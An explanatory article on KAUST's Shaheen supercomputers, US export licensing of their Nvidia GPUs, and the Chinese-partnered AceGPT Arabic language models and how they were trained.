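# Thuwal, KAUST and Saudi Arabia's supercomputing and AI research base

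## Thuwal, the university and its first two supercomputers, 2009 to 2022

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a graduate research university in Thuwal, a small town on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast about 80 kilometres north of Jeddah. Since 2009 it has run a series of supercomputers named Shaheen, Arabic for peregrine falcon. American companies built all of them around American-designed processors, so US export rules have affected who may use them.

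### Founding, money and control

Planning began in 2006, when a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, took charge of the campus and the academic plan. Ali Al-Naimi, then the Saudi oil minister, chaired the team, and American consultants designed the academic structure. Builders broke ground in October 2007, and King Abdullah inaugurated the university on 23 September 2009, with 70 faculty and 400 students from more than 60 countries.

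KAUST admits only graduate students and teaches in English. Every student receives a fellowship that covers tuition, housing and health insurance and includes a monthly stipend. KAUST was the first campus in the kingdom where men and women studied together. The money came from the king. NBC News' *Saudi supercomputer lures researchers* put his gift to the endowment at $10 billion.

KAUST has its own charter and endowment, but it is not at arm's length from the state. The founding provost, Ulaby (2010), in *KAUST An International Independent Graduate Research University*, described an independent university under a "self-perpetuating" board of trustees, meaning one that chooses its own successors. The KAUST School (2017), which educates children on the campus, calls KAUST a private university in its committee charter, though other descriptions call it public. But Al-Naimi chaired the first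 board while serving as a minister. In April 2025, King Salman named the energy minister as the present chairman by royal order, on the crown prince's proposal, as Saudi Gazette reported in *Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman appointed chairman of KAUST Board of Trustees* (2025). KAUST's *Board of Trustees* page lists the minister of the National Guard as his deputy.

As a new university in a conservative country, KAUST had to persuade established scientists to come, and its supercomputer helped. David Keyes, a mathematician who left Columbia University to head a division at KAUST, told NBC News that the machine was "one of the main attractions to me". IBM, which made the machine, helped with the hiring. In KAUST Discovery's *Taking computing to the next level* (2015), Keyes estimated that about 20 percent of the faculty used computing as their main way of making discoveries.

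### How to read a supercomputer's speed

A supercomputer is a large number of separate computers, called nodes, on a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. To simulate the weather over Arabia, a researcher divides the air into millions of boxes and gives each node a share of them. After every step of simulated time, the nodes exchange values at the edges of their shares. The network's speed matters because a node is idle while it waits for its neighbour's values.

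Nodes compute with CPUs, GPUs or both. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in any laptop, has relatively few cores, each of which can follow its own complicated sequence of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. GPUs are therefore well suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in training an AI model. They are less suited to programs with many branches and special cases, and programmers often have to rewrite an old CPU program before it can benefit from a GPU.

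The usual speed test is High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the machine solves a system of *n* linear equations, written *Ax = b*, where *A* is a table of random numbers. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the method must take about (2/3)*n*³ operations, so doubling the number of equations multiplies the work by eight. The measured speed, Rmax, is the number of operations divided by the running time. The theoretical peak speed, Rpeak, is the number of cores multiplied by the clock rate and by the operations each core can do per clock tick. Both are given in petaflop/s (a million billion operations on decimal numbers per second) or teraflop/s (a thousandth of that). Solving a million equations takes roughly 670 million billion operations, which at their measured speeds would take Shaheen I about an hour and Shaheen II about two minutes.

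Twice a year the TOP500 project ranks the machines whose owners submit a result on the HPL benchmark. On the project's *About* page, its organisers complain that politicians take the rank as valid for all applications, when it reflects only how fast a machine solves linear equations. They add that no realistic program uses a machine as efficiently as HPL does, and that a centre choosing a computer should run its own tests. A high HPL score is also weak evidence that a machine trains AI models well, because HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, whereas developers mostly train AI models in 16-bit arithmetic or less.

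### Shaheen I

IBM began building the first Shaheen, a Blue Gene/P, well before the campus could house it. Feder (2008), in *Blue Gene by the Red Sea*, reported that IBM would switch the machine on in stages at its Watson research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, where researchers would work and train on it until it went online in Thuwal the next summer. It was a copy of a machine at Jülich in Germany that then ranked sixth in the world. Neither KAUST nor IBM would disclose the price. Shaheen moved to Thuwal in mid-2009.

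The Blue Gene design used large numbers of slow, low-power processors. Shaheen I had 16 racks of them, with 16,384 nodes of four cores each, or 65,536 cores in total, running at 850 megahertz. TOP500 lists its peak speed as 222.82 teraflop/s. Its first measured speed, 185.17 teraflop/s in June 2009, ranked 14th in the world three months before the university opened. By November a better run had raised the result to 190.90 teraflop/s, but the machine had fallen to 18th place, and six years later the same result ranked 411th.

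Press accounts confuse the machine's peak and measured speeds. TradeArabia's *Kaust IBM supercomputer is ‘Mideast’s fastest’* (2009) gave 185 teraflops as the "peak processing power", but that was the measured speed. IEEE Spectrum's *Saudi Arabia's New Technology University Opens Its Doors* paired 222 teraflops with the machine's 14th-place ranking, which was based on the measured 185.

*Overview of the KAUST’s Cray X40 System*, by Hadri, Kortas and colleagues at the KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory, which runs the machines, is the best account of how people used the Blue Gene. It reports heavy use by environmental scientists, chemists and researchers on combustion and fluid flow, and much less by earth scientists and biologists. Each node had only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for gene sequencing or for reverse time migration, a method that turns seismic echoes into pictures of the rock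 below. Most ready-made commercial programs would not run on the machine.

A KAUST group wrote its own three-dimensional code and used Shaheen I to study magnetic reconnection, the process in which magnetic field lines in a hot, electrically charged gas break and rejoin, releasing energy. Reconnection occurs in solar flares, and it happens faster in nature than classical theory predicts. The group simulated plasmoids, the blobs of gas that form where the field lines reconnect. Hadri and colleagues credit these simulations with helping to explain the difference.

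A second result was Mizan, a program that a KAUST computer science group built to analyse very large networks of linked data. It follows the model of Pregel, Google's system for the same task. Hadri and colleagues, who were also at KAUST, call Mizan the fastest implementation of Pregel but give no timings.

The climate group's dust storm simulations need a large computer. A typical run divided the atmosphere into a grid of 510 by 435 by 40 boxes, nearly nine million in all, and simulated one to three months in one-minute steps. Even a one-month run required about 43,000 steps, each of which updated all the boxes.

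### Shaheen II

KAUST bought the successor, Shaheen II, from Cray, a supercomputer maker then based in Seattle. The contract brought Cray back to the Middle East after nearly 20 years, according to insideHPC's *KAUST to Acquire Cray XC40* (2014). The machine arrived in March 2015 and filled 36 water-cooled cabinets. KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory's *Shaheen II* page lists 6,174 nodes, each with two 16-core Intel Haswell processors, for a total of 197,568 cores. TOP500's *June 2015* (2015) list gives 196,608 cores, or 6,144 nodes, so 30 nodes were apparently not used in the test. Shaheen II entered that list at number 7 and was the first Middle Eastern machine to reach the top ten.

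| | Shaheen I | Shaheen II |
|---|---|---|
| Model | IBM Blue Gene/P | Cray XC40 |
| Nodes | 16,384 | 6,174 |
| Cores | 65,536 | 197,568 |
| Memory per node | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| Peak speed (Rpeak) | 0.223 petaflop/s | 7.235 petaflop/s |
| Best measured speed (Rmax) | 0.191 petaflop/s | 5.537 petaflop/s |
| Power listed by TOP500 | 504 kW | 2,834 kW |
| Best TOP500 rank | 14 (June 2009) | 7 (June 2015) |

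The second machine was 29 times as fast as the first by measured speed. In insideHPC's *KAUST Empowers Researchers to Think Big* (2016), Keyes also described it as six times more power efficient. The TOP500 data match his figure when efficiency is calculated as peak speed divided by power, but using measured speed gives a gain closer to five times.

Hadri and colleagues explain that the data centre could spare only 2.3 megawatts for Shaheen II until Shaheen I shut down at the end of 2015, with 2.8 megawatts available temporarily for the HPL test. The run that earned Shaheen II seventh place therefore drew more power than was available for its first months of daily work. To stay under the limit, staff were testing scheduling software that would read total consumption every 30 seconds and slow running jobs when it rose too high.

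Shaheen II had no GPUs, which was ordinary in 2015. Only 90 of the 500 machines on the June TOP500 list had accelerators (GPUs and other chips that take over the heavy arithmetic), and just two of the top ten used Nvidia GPUs. For six months, KAUST's staff logged which programs and software libraries people used on Shaheen I, and they drew on those records to design the tests for choosing its successor, much as TOP500 recommends. The users' programs were mostly simulations written for CPUs. Hadri and colleagues argue that a machine of identical CPU nodes suited "most, if not all" of them, and also suited Saudi companies, which relied on commercial software. Shaheen II had 32 times as much memory per node as Shaheen I, so it could run seismic imaging that had not fitted on the older machine.

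The same staff expected to add accelerators in 2017 and to adapt most of the workload to them. It seems this never happened. The laboratory's page on Shaheen II lists only the Intel nodes, and The Next Platform described the machine as CPU-only in 2022, though it wrongly gave the measured 5.5 petaflops as the theoretical peak.

By then Shaheen II's lack of GPUs had become a handicap for anyone at KAUST who wanted to train large AI models on the university's main machine. Using the June 2024 TOP500 list, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood calculated that one Nvidia H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, contributes 36 to 43 teraflop/s to an HPL result. At that rate, some 130 to 150 H100s would match all 36 cabinets of Shaheen II on HPL. This understates the H100's advantage for AI, because HPL counts only 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 is many times faster in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training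 than in 64-bit, while a Haswell processor at most doubles its speed by dropping to 32 bits and has no 16-bit arithmetic. Shaheen II was still useful for simulation with older codes that run well on CPUs. But its rank had fallen to 97th by June 2022, the year KAUST ordered Shaheen III with Nvidia GPUs.

### American conditions on a Saudi machine

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, and it often sets conditions on who may use the item and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for computers. In its older guidance, *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, BIS told exporters they needed a licence whenever they knew the computer would be used for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

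BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The July 2009 edition, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* of the Export Administration Regulations, dates from just before KAUST opened. It included the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an and Northwestern Polytechnical University, also in China. Because the list is organised by institution, Chinese nationality alone does not put a student on it.

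The United States sorted countries into tiers for computer exports, and in the early 2000s Saudi Arabia was in Tier 3, along with China, India, Israel and Russia. Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria were in the most restricted group. Exporters who shipped computers to Tier 3 countries had to file extra reports after delivery, and this requirement was still in the Commerce Control List of the Export Administration Regulations a decade later.

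KAUST used these categories in its own rules. While the first two Shaheens were in use, it refused access to nationals of Syria, Iran, Sudan, Cuba and North Korea because IBM and Cray had to comply with US export regulations. The KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory (2024) dates version 1.0 of its conditions of use, marked "Final Draft", to 2 October 2009, nine days after the inauguration. The March 2024 version allows access to organisations and nationals of Tiers 1 to 3, and to anyone the US government has specifically approved in the export licence. It forbids intelligence work and any use for weapons, rockets or military drones. The wording in force in 2009 or 2015 may have differed, but the laboratory was already revising its list of "tier 4 countries" in January 2021, when Shaheen II was its main machine. If its tiers matched the American ones, Chinese researchers could apply for time on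 Shaheen II. The document's revision history first mentions a check on users' organisations in November 2022, two months after the laboratory updated the rules for Shaheen III.

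## The chip orders and the concern about Chinese researchers, 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 KAUST ordered Shaheen III from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had bought Cray three years earlier. According to insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’*, seven cabinets would hold 704 GPU nodes, each with four of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips. Each superchip, also called the GH200, joins one Grace CPU to one Hopper GPU, the same GPU generation as the H100. The CPU partition would have 4,608 nodes, each with two 96-core AMD processors. insideHPC gives 4,608 as the number of nodes per cabinet, but it must be the total, because that many nodes would have exactly the 884,736 cores listed for the entire system.

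HPE and KAUST expected Shaheen III to be 20 times as fast as Shaheen II, which implies about 110 petaflop/s, and to be fully operational in 2023. Most of the research they planned was simulation of the kind KAUST already did, covering combustion, climate, the Red Sea and the Arabian tectonic plate. But the order also included HPE's software for sharing a cluster among people who train AI models.

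### How many Nvidia chips?

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia, through KAUST, had bought at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about $40,000 each. Nvidia was to deliver them by the end of the year. MEED's *Saudi Arabia and UAE acquire Nvidia chips* (2023) put their value at $120 million. Data Center Dynamics, summarising the Financial Times story, added that KAUST already owned at least 200 A100s, the generation before the H100, and was building Shaheen III with 700 Grace Hopper chips.

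KAUST's order was small for Nvidia but large for a university. TechSpot put Nvidia's expected H100 shipments for 2023 at about 550,000, so KAUST's share was roughly half a percent. By comparison, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had trained Falcon, the United Arab Emirates' best-known language model, on 384 A100s.

The figure of 700 Grace Hoppers is probably the number of nodes, not superchips. HPE's order was for 704 nodes with four superchips each, or 2,816 superchips. TOP500's later entry for the GPU partition supports that total. It lists 574,464 cores, and each superchip counts as 204 cores (72 CPU cores plus the 132 processing units of its GPU), which gives exactly 2,816 superchips.

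The "3,000 H100s" may be Shaheen III's 2,816 superchips, with the number rounded up and the name replaced by that of Nvidia's better-known product. Both were due by the end of 2023, and at $40,000 each the superchips would have cost $113 million. TechSpot wrote that KAUST was using the 3,000 chips to build Shaheen III. Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia and UAE snap up Nvidia chips* confused the products in a different way, reporting that 700 "H100 chips" powered the machine.

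This is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. Data Center Dynamics lists the H100s and the Grace Hoppers as separate items, and "at least 3,000" is more than 2,816. (Adding the 200 A100s gives 3,016, which may be a coincidence.) If these were two separate purchases, KAUST would have had about 5,800 Hopper GPUs on order, twice as many as HPE announced.

### Chinese researchers and Chinese partners

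TechSpot, summarizing the August story, also reported that Chinese researchers were using the chips to create a large language model, and that they could not study or work in the United States because they had graduated from universities on the Entity List. The timing is doubtful, since Nvidia had not yet delivered the H100s. The legal explanation is also incorrect, because the Entity List covers only exports. The visa restriction comes from Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020. It suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy". Some universities fall under both measures, which is probably why the press conflated them.

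KAUST had many Chinese researchers. According to university figures quoted by the pseudonymous Masa Rick in *China and the Middle East*, about 20 percent of students, 34 percent of postdoctoral researchers and 9 percent of "distinguished faculty" came from mainland China. DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) took the same shares of students and postdocs from KAUST's website. The postdoc figure is the most relevant to who used the machines, because postdocs do much of the daily work of computational research. It does not show how many of the Chinese postdocs worked on AI.

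KAUST was also building ties with institutions in Shenzhen. In March 2023 its president, Tony Chan, led a delegation there to sign cooperation agreements, as Saudi Gazette's *KAUST partnerships in China to accelerate knowledge, technology exchange* (2023) reported. The partners included the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. In September the mayor of Shenzhen came to KAUST with 50 representatives of the city's institutions and signed more agreements. Arab News' *KAUST collaborates with Chinese academic institutions to spur innovation* (2023) lists technology transfer and talent exchange among the subjects. According to Saudi Gazette, the mayor, the Chinese ambassador and Jinchao Xu, a KAUST mathematician, were among the speakers at a reception in Riyadh.

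Washington tended to see such visits as Chinese influence. In *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad (2023) argue that Saudi priorities drove the relationship. The Saudi state had been looking abroad for technology since the 1970s, and in the 1980s its main research agency worked with the United States, Canada and Taiwan. The country bought a great deal of technology but produced little, and it used foreign partners and recruits to try to change that. KAUST recruited its first three presidents from universities in Singapore, California and Hong Kong.

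The Carnegie study also found that Saudi elites strongly preferred to work with the West on science and technology, as Zhuang reported in *‘Saudi priorities’ steering science and tech cooperation with China, report says*. Consistent with that finding, 48 percent of the recipients of the kingdom's scholarships between 2005 and 2015 went to the United States. At KAUST, though, cooperation with mainland Chinese institutions grew out of personal links formed on campus, according to DW's summary of the study. KAUST recruits a third of its postdocs from China, so such links will form whatever its leaders prefer.

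### AceGPT

The Financial Times returned to the subject in October 2023, reporting fears inside KAUST that the university could lose access to American chips because of its work with Chinese researchers. The article pointed to AceGPT, an Arabic language model that Xu had helped develop. TechSpot's summary of the August story does not name the model then under development, which may or may not have been AceGPT.

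KAUST, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, jointly developed AceGPT, an Arabic large language model. The Shenzhen institute's page for the model gives the launch date as 16 September 2023, the day before Arab News reported the new Shenzhen agreements. Most of the team was in Shenzhen. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists 20 authors, five of them at KAUST. Shenzhen programmes, China's National Natural Science Foundation and KAUST funded the work.

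The team wanted to fix what it called the localisation issue. Developers often trained Arabic chatbots on questions and answers translated from English, and the chatbots' answers still reflected a Western outlook. The team put 20 general questions in Arabic to Jais, a rival model from the Emirates, and only 3 of the 25 people mentioned in its answers were Arabs. AceGPT's answers mentioned 62 people, half of them Arabs.

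Huang and colleagues started with Llama 2, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. They used the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and trained them further in three stages.

The researchers first trained both models on more text. The smaller model got another 30 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Of these, 19.2 billion were Arabic, and the rest were English to preserve the model's ability in that language. The larger model got only 10 billion because the team was short of computing power. To save more computing power, the researchers kept Llama 2's vocabulary, which has the Arabic letters but almost no Arabic words. AceGPT therefore had to generate Arabic answers nearly letter by letter, which made it slow.

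The team then used instruction tuning, in which a model learns to answer requests by imitating examples. They collected about 43,000 questions that Arabic speakers had asked on the website Quora and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer them in Arabic. GPT-4 gives different answers in different languages. When asked in English whether a woman may confess her love to a man, it discussed changing social norms, but in Arabic it discussed Islamic teaching and modesty. The team wanted answers like the Arabic one. Other public datasets, most of them translated into Arabic and given new answers, brought the total to about 363,000 examples.

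The last stage adjusted the model to local values by reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The smaller AceGPT wrote two answers to each of 40,000 questions, and GPT-4 chose the better one under instructions to respect Arab culture, customs, beliefs and laws. GPT-4 had a habit of preferring whichever answer came first, about 80 percent of the time, so the researchers asked twice with the order reversed and kept only the 12,000 pairs on which it was consistent. In a check of 800 examples its choices correlated at 0.84 with those of people. The team added 12,000 pairs that humans had judged and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. For a question *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, training minimises the average of

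−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y_c*) − *r*(*x*, *y_r*) )

where *r* is the score that the reward model gives and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, it falls to 0.13. AceGPT then practised on 30,000 new questions and shifted towards answers with high scores.

This last stage raised the smaller model's score from 42 to 70 percent on a test of Arab culture and values that the team had built with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The larger model gained less than one point, reaching 75 percent. The 13-billion-parameter Jais scored 61 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.

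In AceGPT's most favorable result, GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the larger model 100.9 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on 80 general questions. That result needs some caution because GPT-4 had also written many of the training answers and picked the preferred ones. Human judges, all native Arabic speakers, preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo in 27 percent of comparisons and AceGPT in 16 percent, and called the rest ties. They clearly preferred AceGPT to Jais. On school and professional exam questions translated into Arabic, AceGPT got 40 percent right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 49 percent.

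An independent test of AceGPT gave a similar result. In *ArabicMMLU*, Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the larger chat model scored 52 percent on exam questions written in Arabic, where random guessing would score 29 percent. So AceGPT was a good open Arabic model for its time, but somewhat weaker than the free version of ChatGPT. *ALLaM* (July 2024), the paper on a later Saudi model, still named AceGPT and Jais as the most prominent models for Arabic.

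This work needed little hardware. The further training on text used 24 A100s, and the instruction tuning used eight. Training both models on the additional text took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which 24 A100s can do in one to two weeks. It is unclear whether those GPUs were in Thuwal or Shenzhen. KAUST owned at least 200 A100s, but Chinese institutions could also buy them freely until the United States restricted sales in 2022.

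### AceGPT's successors

*Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the next version, AraLLaMA, which was trained on 2,368 Ascend 910A processors from the Chinese company Huawei and no American GPUs. The work was done under a joint laboratory of KAUST and the Shenzhen institute, and the larger model took 11 days to train. Like AceGPT, AraLLaMA started from Llama 2, but it was trained on 480 billion tokens, 48 times as many as the larger AceGPT.

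To address the spelling problem, the AraLLaMA team added 12,800 Arabic word pieces to the vocabulary in 16 stages, roughly doubling the number each time to avoid introducing too many unfamiliar pieces at once. The new vocabulary reduced a sample of 39 million Arabic words from 210 million tokens in Llama 2 to 67 million. AraLLaMA generated about 20 words a second, compared with fewer than five for Llama 2.

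The chat version scored 62 percent on ArabicMMLU, nine points above AceGPT in the same comparison. Vocabulary probably explains little of that gain, because the two models were only 1.5 points apart before instruction tuning. The larger set of instruction examples is a likelier cause. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), which identifies this model as AceGPT version 1.5, gives the number as 3.6 million, ten times as many as before.

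The team released AceGPT-v2 in June 2024, according to FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2* (2024) page. It moved to Meta's newer Llama 3 and reached 70 billion parameters. *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes its main novelty, which was to clean up the text before training the model on it. GPT-4 rewrote 10,000 passages to remove errors, hate and violence while keeping the facts. Qwen, a small Chinese model, was trained to imitate the rewriting and then processed 10 billion tokens. Llama 3 was already good enough at Arabic to leave little room for improvement. The largest AceGPT-v2 model averaged 69.9 over five Arabic tests, against 69.0 for the unmodified Llama 3.

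### Resale, remote access and work on site

The Chinese presence at KAUST raised three possible dangers to American chip policy, some much better supported by evidence than others. Reporting in 2023 tended to treat them as one.

KAUST, or someone there, might have sent chips on to China. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told DW that the main American concern about the region was that Chinese firms might use Middle Eastern countries to get chips they could not buy themselves. The evidence DW cited was general. A 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington found that the Chinese military bought most of its AI chips through intermediaries, and vendors in a Reuters investigation of China's underground chip trade named companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore as their sources.

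Masa Rick calls "skirting US chip sanctions" perhaps the greatest benefit to China of working with Gulf universities, but gives no instance of a chip going from KAUST to China. Reconciling the chip counts matters here because superchips built into Shaheen III's liquid-cooled cabinets would be hard to remove unnoticed, while 3,000 H100s in ordinary servers would be easier to move.

Remote use is harder to rule out, because a researcher in Shenzhen with an account in Thuwal could use the chips over the internet without moving them. A project with 15 authors in Shenzhen and five at KAUST would have had an obvious opportunity to do this, but there is no evidence beyond the opportunity. AceGPT needed so few GPUs that the Shenzhen partners could have supplied them, and the joint team had more than two thousand Huawei processors for AraLLaMA. KAUST's supercomputing laboratory was also checking users'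 organisations by 2023, though a check on paper reveals little about how often anyone shared a password or ran a colleague's job.

Chinese nationals certainly used the chips on site, since they made up a third of the postdocs. The dispute is over whether this did any harm. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told DW that officials probably worried more about espionage, reverse-engineering and unintended transfer than about deliberate deliveries by the Gulf states. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, later suggested to DW that China might benefit less from the chips themselves than from sending people to work in the region and learn. An export licence cannot recover the skills that someone takes home after training a model on thousands of GPUs.

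There is a good case that AceGPT, at least, was ordinary open science. The team published its methods and put the code, data and models online, where Americans could download them as easily as anyone in China. AceGPT was built on one American model and trained with the help of another. Improving a model's Arabic has no obvious military use, and Saudi and Chinese officials publicly celebrated the partnership. Mixed teams like this are normal in AI research worldwide.

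The Shenzhen institute had commercial aims. It says on its AceGPT page that the project serves Chinese companies expanding into the Middle East and helps them adapt their software and hardware to the market. This trade promotion gave American officials a reason to see the project as part of a technological rivalry, but it is not evidence of smuggling or military work. Based on the reports, resale and remote use at KAUST were conjecture, and the real disagreement was about whether Chinese scientists should gain experience on American chips in a third country.

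KAUST could not settle that question because Washington controlled the chip supply. The fears inside the university had a practical basis. At the end of August 2023, days after the first Financial Times story, Nvidia disclosed that the United States had extended its licence requirement to some Middle Eastern countries. According to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*, Chan's successor as president, the Australian neuroscientist Edward Byrne, signalled soon after his appointment that KAUST would put American technology first and cut its ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips.

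## Shaheen III and the US licence for its GPUs, 2023 to 2026

Shaheen III's CPU partition, which contained no Nvidia chips, arrived on time. It entered the TOP500 list at number 20 in November 2023, and KAUST (2023) announced that it had the most powerful supercomputer in the Middle East, about six times as fast as Shaheen II. The original promise was a machine 20 times as fast. Most of the remaining speed was to come from the 704 GPU nodes. KAUST did not mention these nodes in the announcement, though it referred to a "first phase" of research.

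The CPU partition is a conventional machine for simulation. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer* page, each of its 4,608 nodes has 384 gigabytes of memory, and together they run the HPL benchmark at 35.6 petaflop/s. Each node has three times the memory of a Shaheen II node but six times the cores, so memory per core fell from 4 gigabytes to 2. Programs that need more than 2 gigabytes per core have to leave some cores idle.

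### The wait for the GPUs

KAUST took ownership of the GPUs nearly two years later. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) dates the "acceptance and ownership transfer" from HPE to October 2025 and says the transfer complied fully with the conditions of the BIS export licence. At acceptance, a buyer tests a machine against the contract, so the GPUs must have been installed and running by then.

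KAUST did not give a shipping date, but the machine's TOP500 entry narrows down when it began running. The entry lists 2025 as the installation year and version 25.2.0 of Nvidia's HPL program as the test software. Nvidia numbers these releases by year and month, so the test cannot have taken place before February 2025. The partition first appeared on the November list. The hardware could have reached Thuwal earlier and remained switched off.

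KAUST did not explain the delay either, but US licensing is the most likely cause of at least the last year of it. A chip shortage may have caused some of the delay, because the GH200 was new in 2023 and Nvidia could not meet demand for its chips. But Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500 list, date the Swiss machine Alps to 2024. Alps uses the same HPE node design as Shaheen III, and its core count corresponds to 10,400 superchips, nearly four times KAUST's 2,816. If HPE could supply that many to Lugano in 2024, a shortage hardly explains why KAUST waited until October 2025. Saudi Arabia needed a licence for the superchips at the time, while Switzerland did not.

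In its announcement, KAUST mentioned conditions on the licence but did not describe them or say when BIS set them. The supercomputing laboratory's rules of March 2024 restrict users by nationality and organisation, but also admit anyone the US government has approved in the export licence. That suggests licences for KAUST's machines can name particular users or groups. But the laboratory issued those rules 19 months before the handover, and the terms for the GPUs may be stricter.

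The mention of an ownership transfer may also matter, because US export law can require permission to pass a controlled item to a new user within a foreign country, as well as to ship it there. HPE could therefore have owned the GPUs when it installed them in Thuwal and still have needed US permission to hand them over.

### American chip rules and the reports about KAUST

The press reports about KAUST's Chinese researchers came too late to have caused the first American restriction. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement for some Middle Eastern customers at the end of August 2023, after the first Financial Times story, but said in the same filing that the US government had told it about the requirement during the quarter that ended on 30 July.

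A general rule followed on 17 October 2023. BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, until then aimed mainly at China, to dozens of other countries, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It measured chips by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800. A Hopper GPU performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

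989 × 16 = 15,824,

more than three times the limit.

Buyers in Saudi Arabia needed a licence, but BIS would start from a presumption of approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial. The presumption of approval applied to a Saudi university regardless of its postdocs' nationality.

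The Financial Times's second article, on the fears inside KAUST, appeared in the same month as this rule. It is very unlikely to have shaped the rule, a long regulation covering dozens of countries that officials had been drafting for months. The reporting could have affected KAUST's own licence, because American officials decide such applications case by case and KAUST's was probably still open when both articles appeared. Officials may have asked harder questions about the Shenzhen partnerships as a result, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

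KAUST had a reason to reassure Washington when Edward Byrne made his statement about American technology in the autumn of 2024. Shaheen III's CPU partition had been on the TOP500 list for almost a year, but its GPU partition was still missing. Other Saudi institutions also had reason to reassure Washington. GZERO Media noted that the chief executive of Alat, a technology investor backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, had promised in May to divest from China if the United States asked. The Saudi data and AI authority had announced a deal for 5,000 Nvidia chips, subject to American approval.

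Byrne's promise to cut ties with China was conditional and did not mean he had cut them. KAUST took ownership of the GPUs about a year later, so its ties with China did not stop it from getting the machine. KAUST may have given up some Chinese cooperation, the rules on who could log in may have been tightened, or American officials may have decided that the cooperation had never been a serious problem. KAUST's announcement of the handover quotes executives from HPE and Nvidia and mentions no Chinese partner, but a press release about an American-built machine probably wouldn't mention one anyway.

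The US government changed its general policy twice while KAUST waited. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and everyone else, including Saudi Arabia, came under a national quota. For most countries in the middle group, the quota was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could also get up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the quota. KAUST's 2,816 GPUs come to 44.6 million units, too many for one year's exemption but less than 6 percent of a national quota.

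On 13 May 2025, while President Trump was in Riyadh, his administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. The October 2023 licence requirement remained, so Saudi buyers went back to applying for chips one licence at a time. BIS could have approved KAUST's GPUs under either president.

In November 2025, soon after KAUST's approval, the Commerce Department authorised much larger sales to Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company, and G42, an Emirati AI group. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. That was more than 12 times as many chips as KAUST had ordered, and the chips were faster. By the time KAUST's machine was ready, Washington was willing to license commercial AI clusters in the Gulf that were far larger than the university's supercomputer.

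In July 2026 the United States eased its rules for the Emirates. BIS sets licence requirements by destination, so this change does not by itself affect Saudi buyers.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. This rule addresses remote use, the risk at KAUST that was hardest to rule out in 2023. It is aimed at commercial renting, which is very different from a Chinese postdoc working on campus. A joint project that gave a Shenzhen partner a large share of the GPUs would be closer to its target, particularly if the partner was working for Chinese companies.

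### What the two partitions can do

The GPU partition runs at 122.8 petaflop/s on the HPL benchmark, more than three times as fast as the CPU partition and 22 times as fast as Shaheen II. HPE and KAUST delivered the speed they had promised, but two years late.

| | CPU partition | GPU partition |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4,608 | 704 |
| Processors per node | Two 96-core AMD CPUs | Four GH200 superchips |
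| HPL speed | 35.66 petaflop/s | 122.80 petaflop/s |
| HPCG speed | 0.65 petaflop/s | 1.21 petaflop/s |
| First TOP500 rank | 20 (November 2023) | 18 (November 2025) |
| TOP500 rank, June 2026 | 64 | 22 |
| HPCG rank, June 2026 | 31 | 17 |

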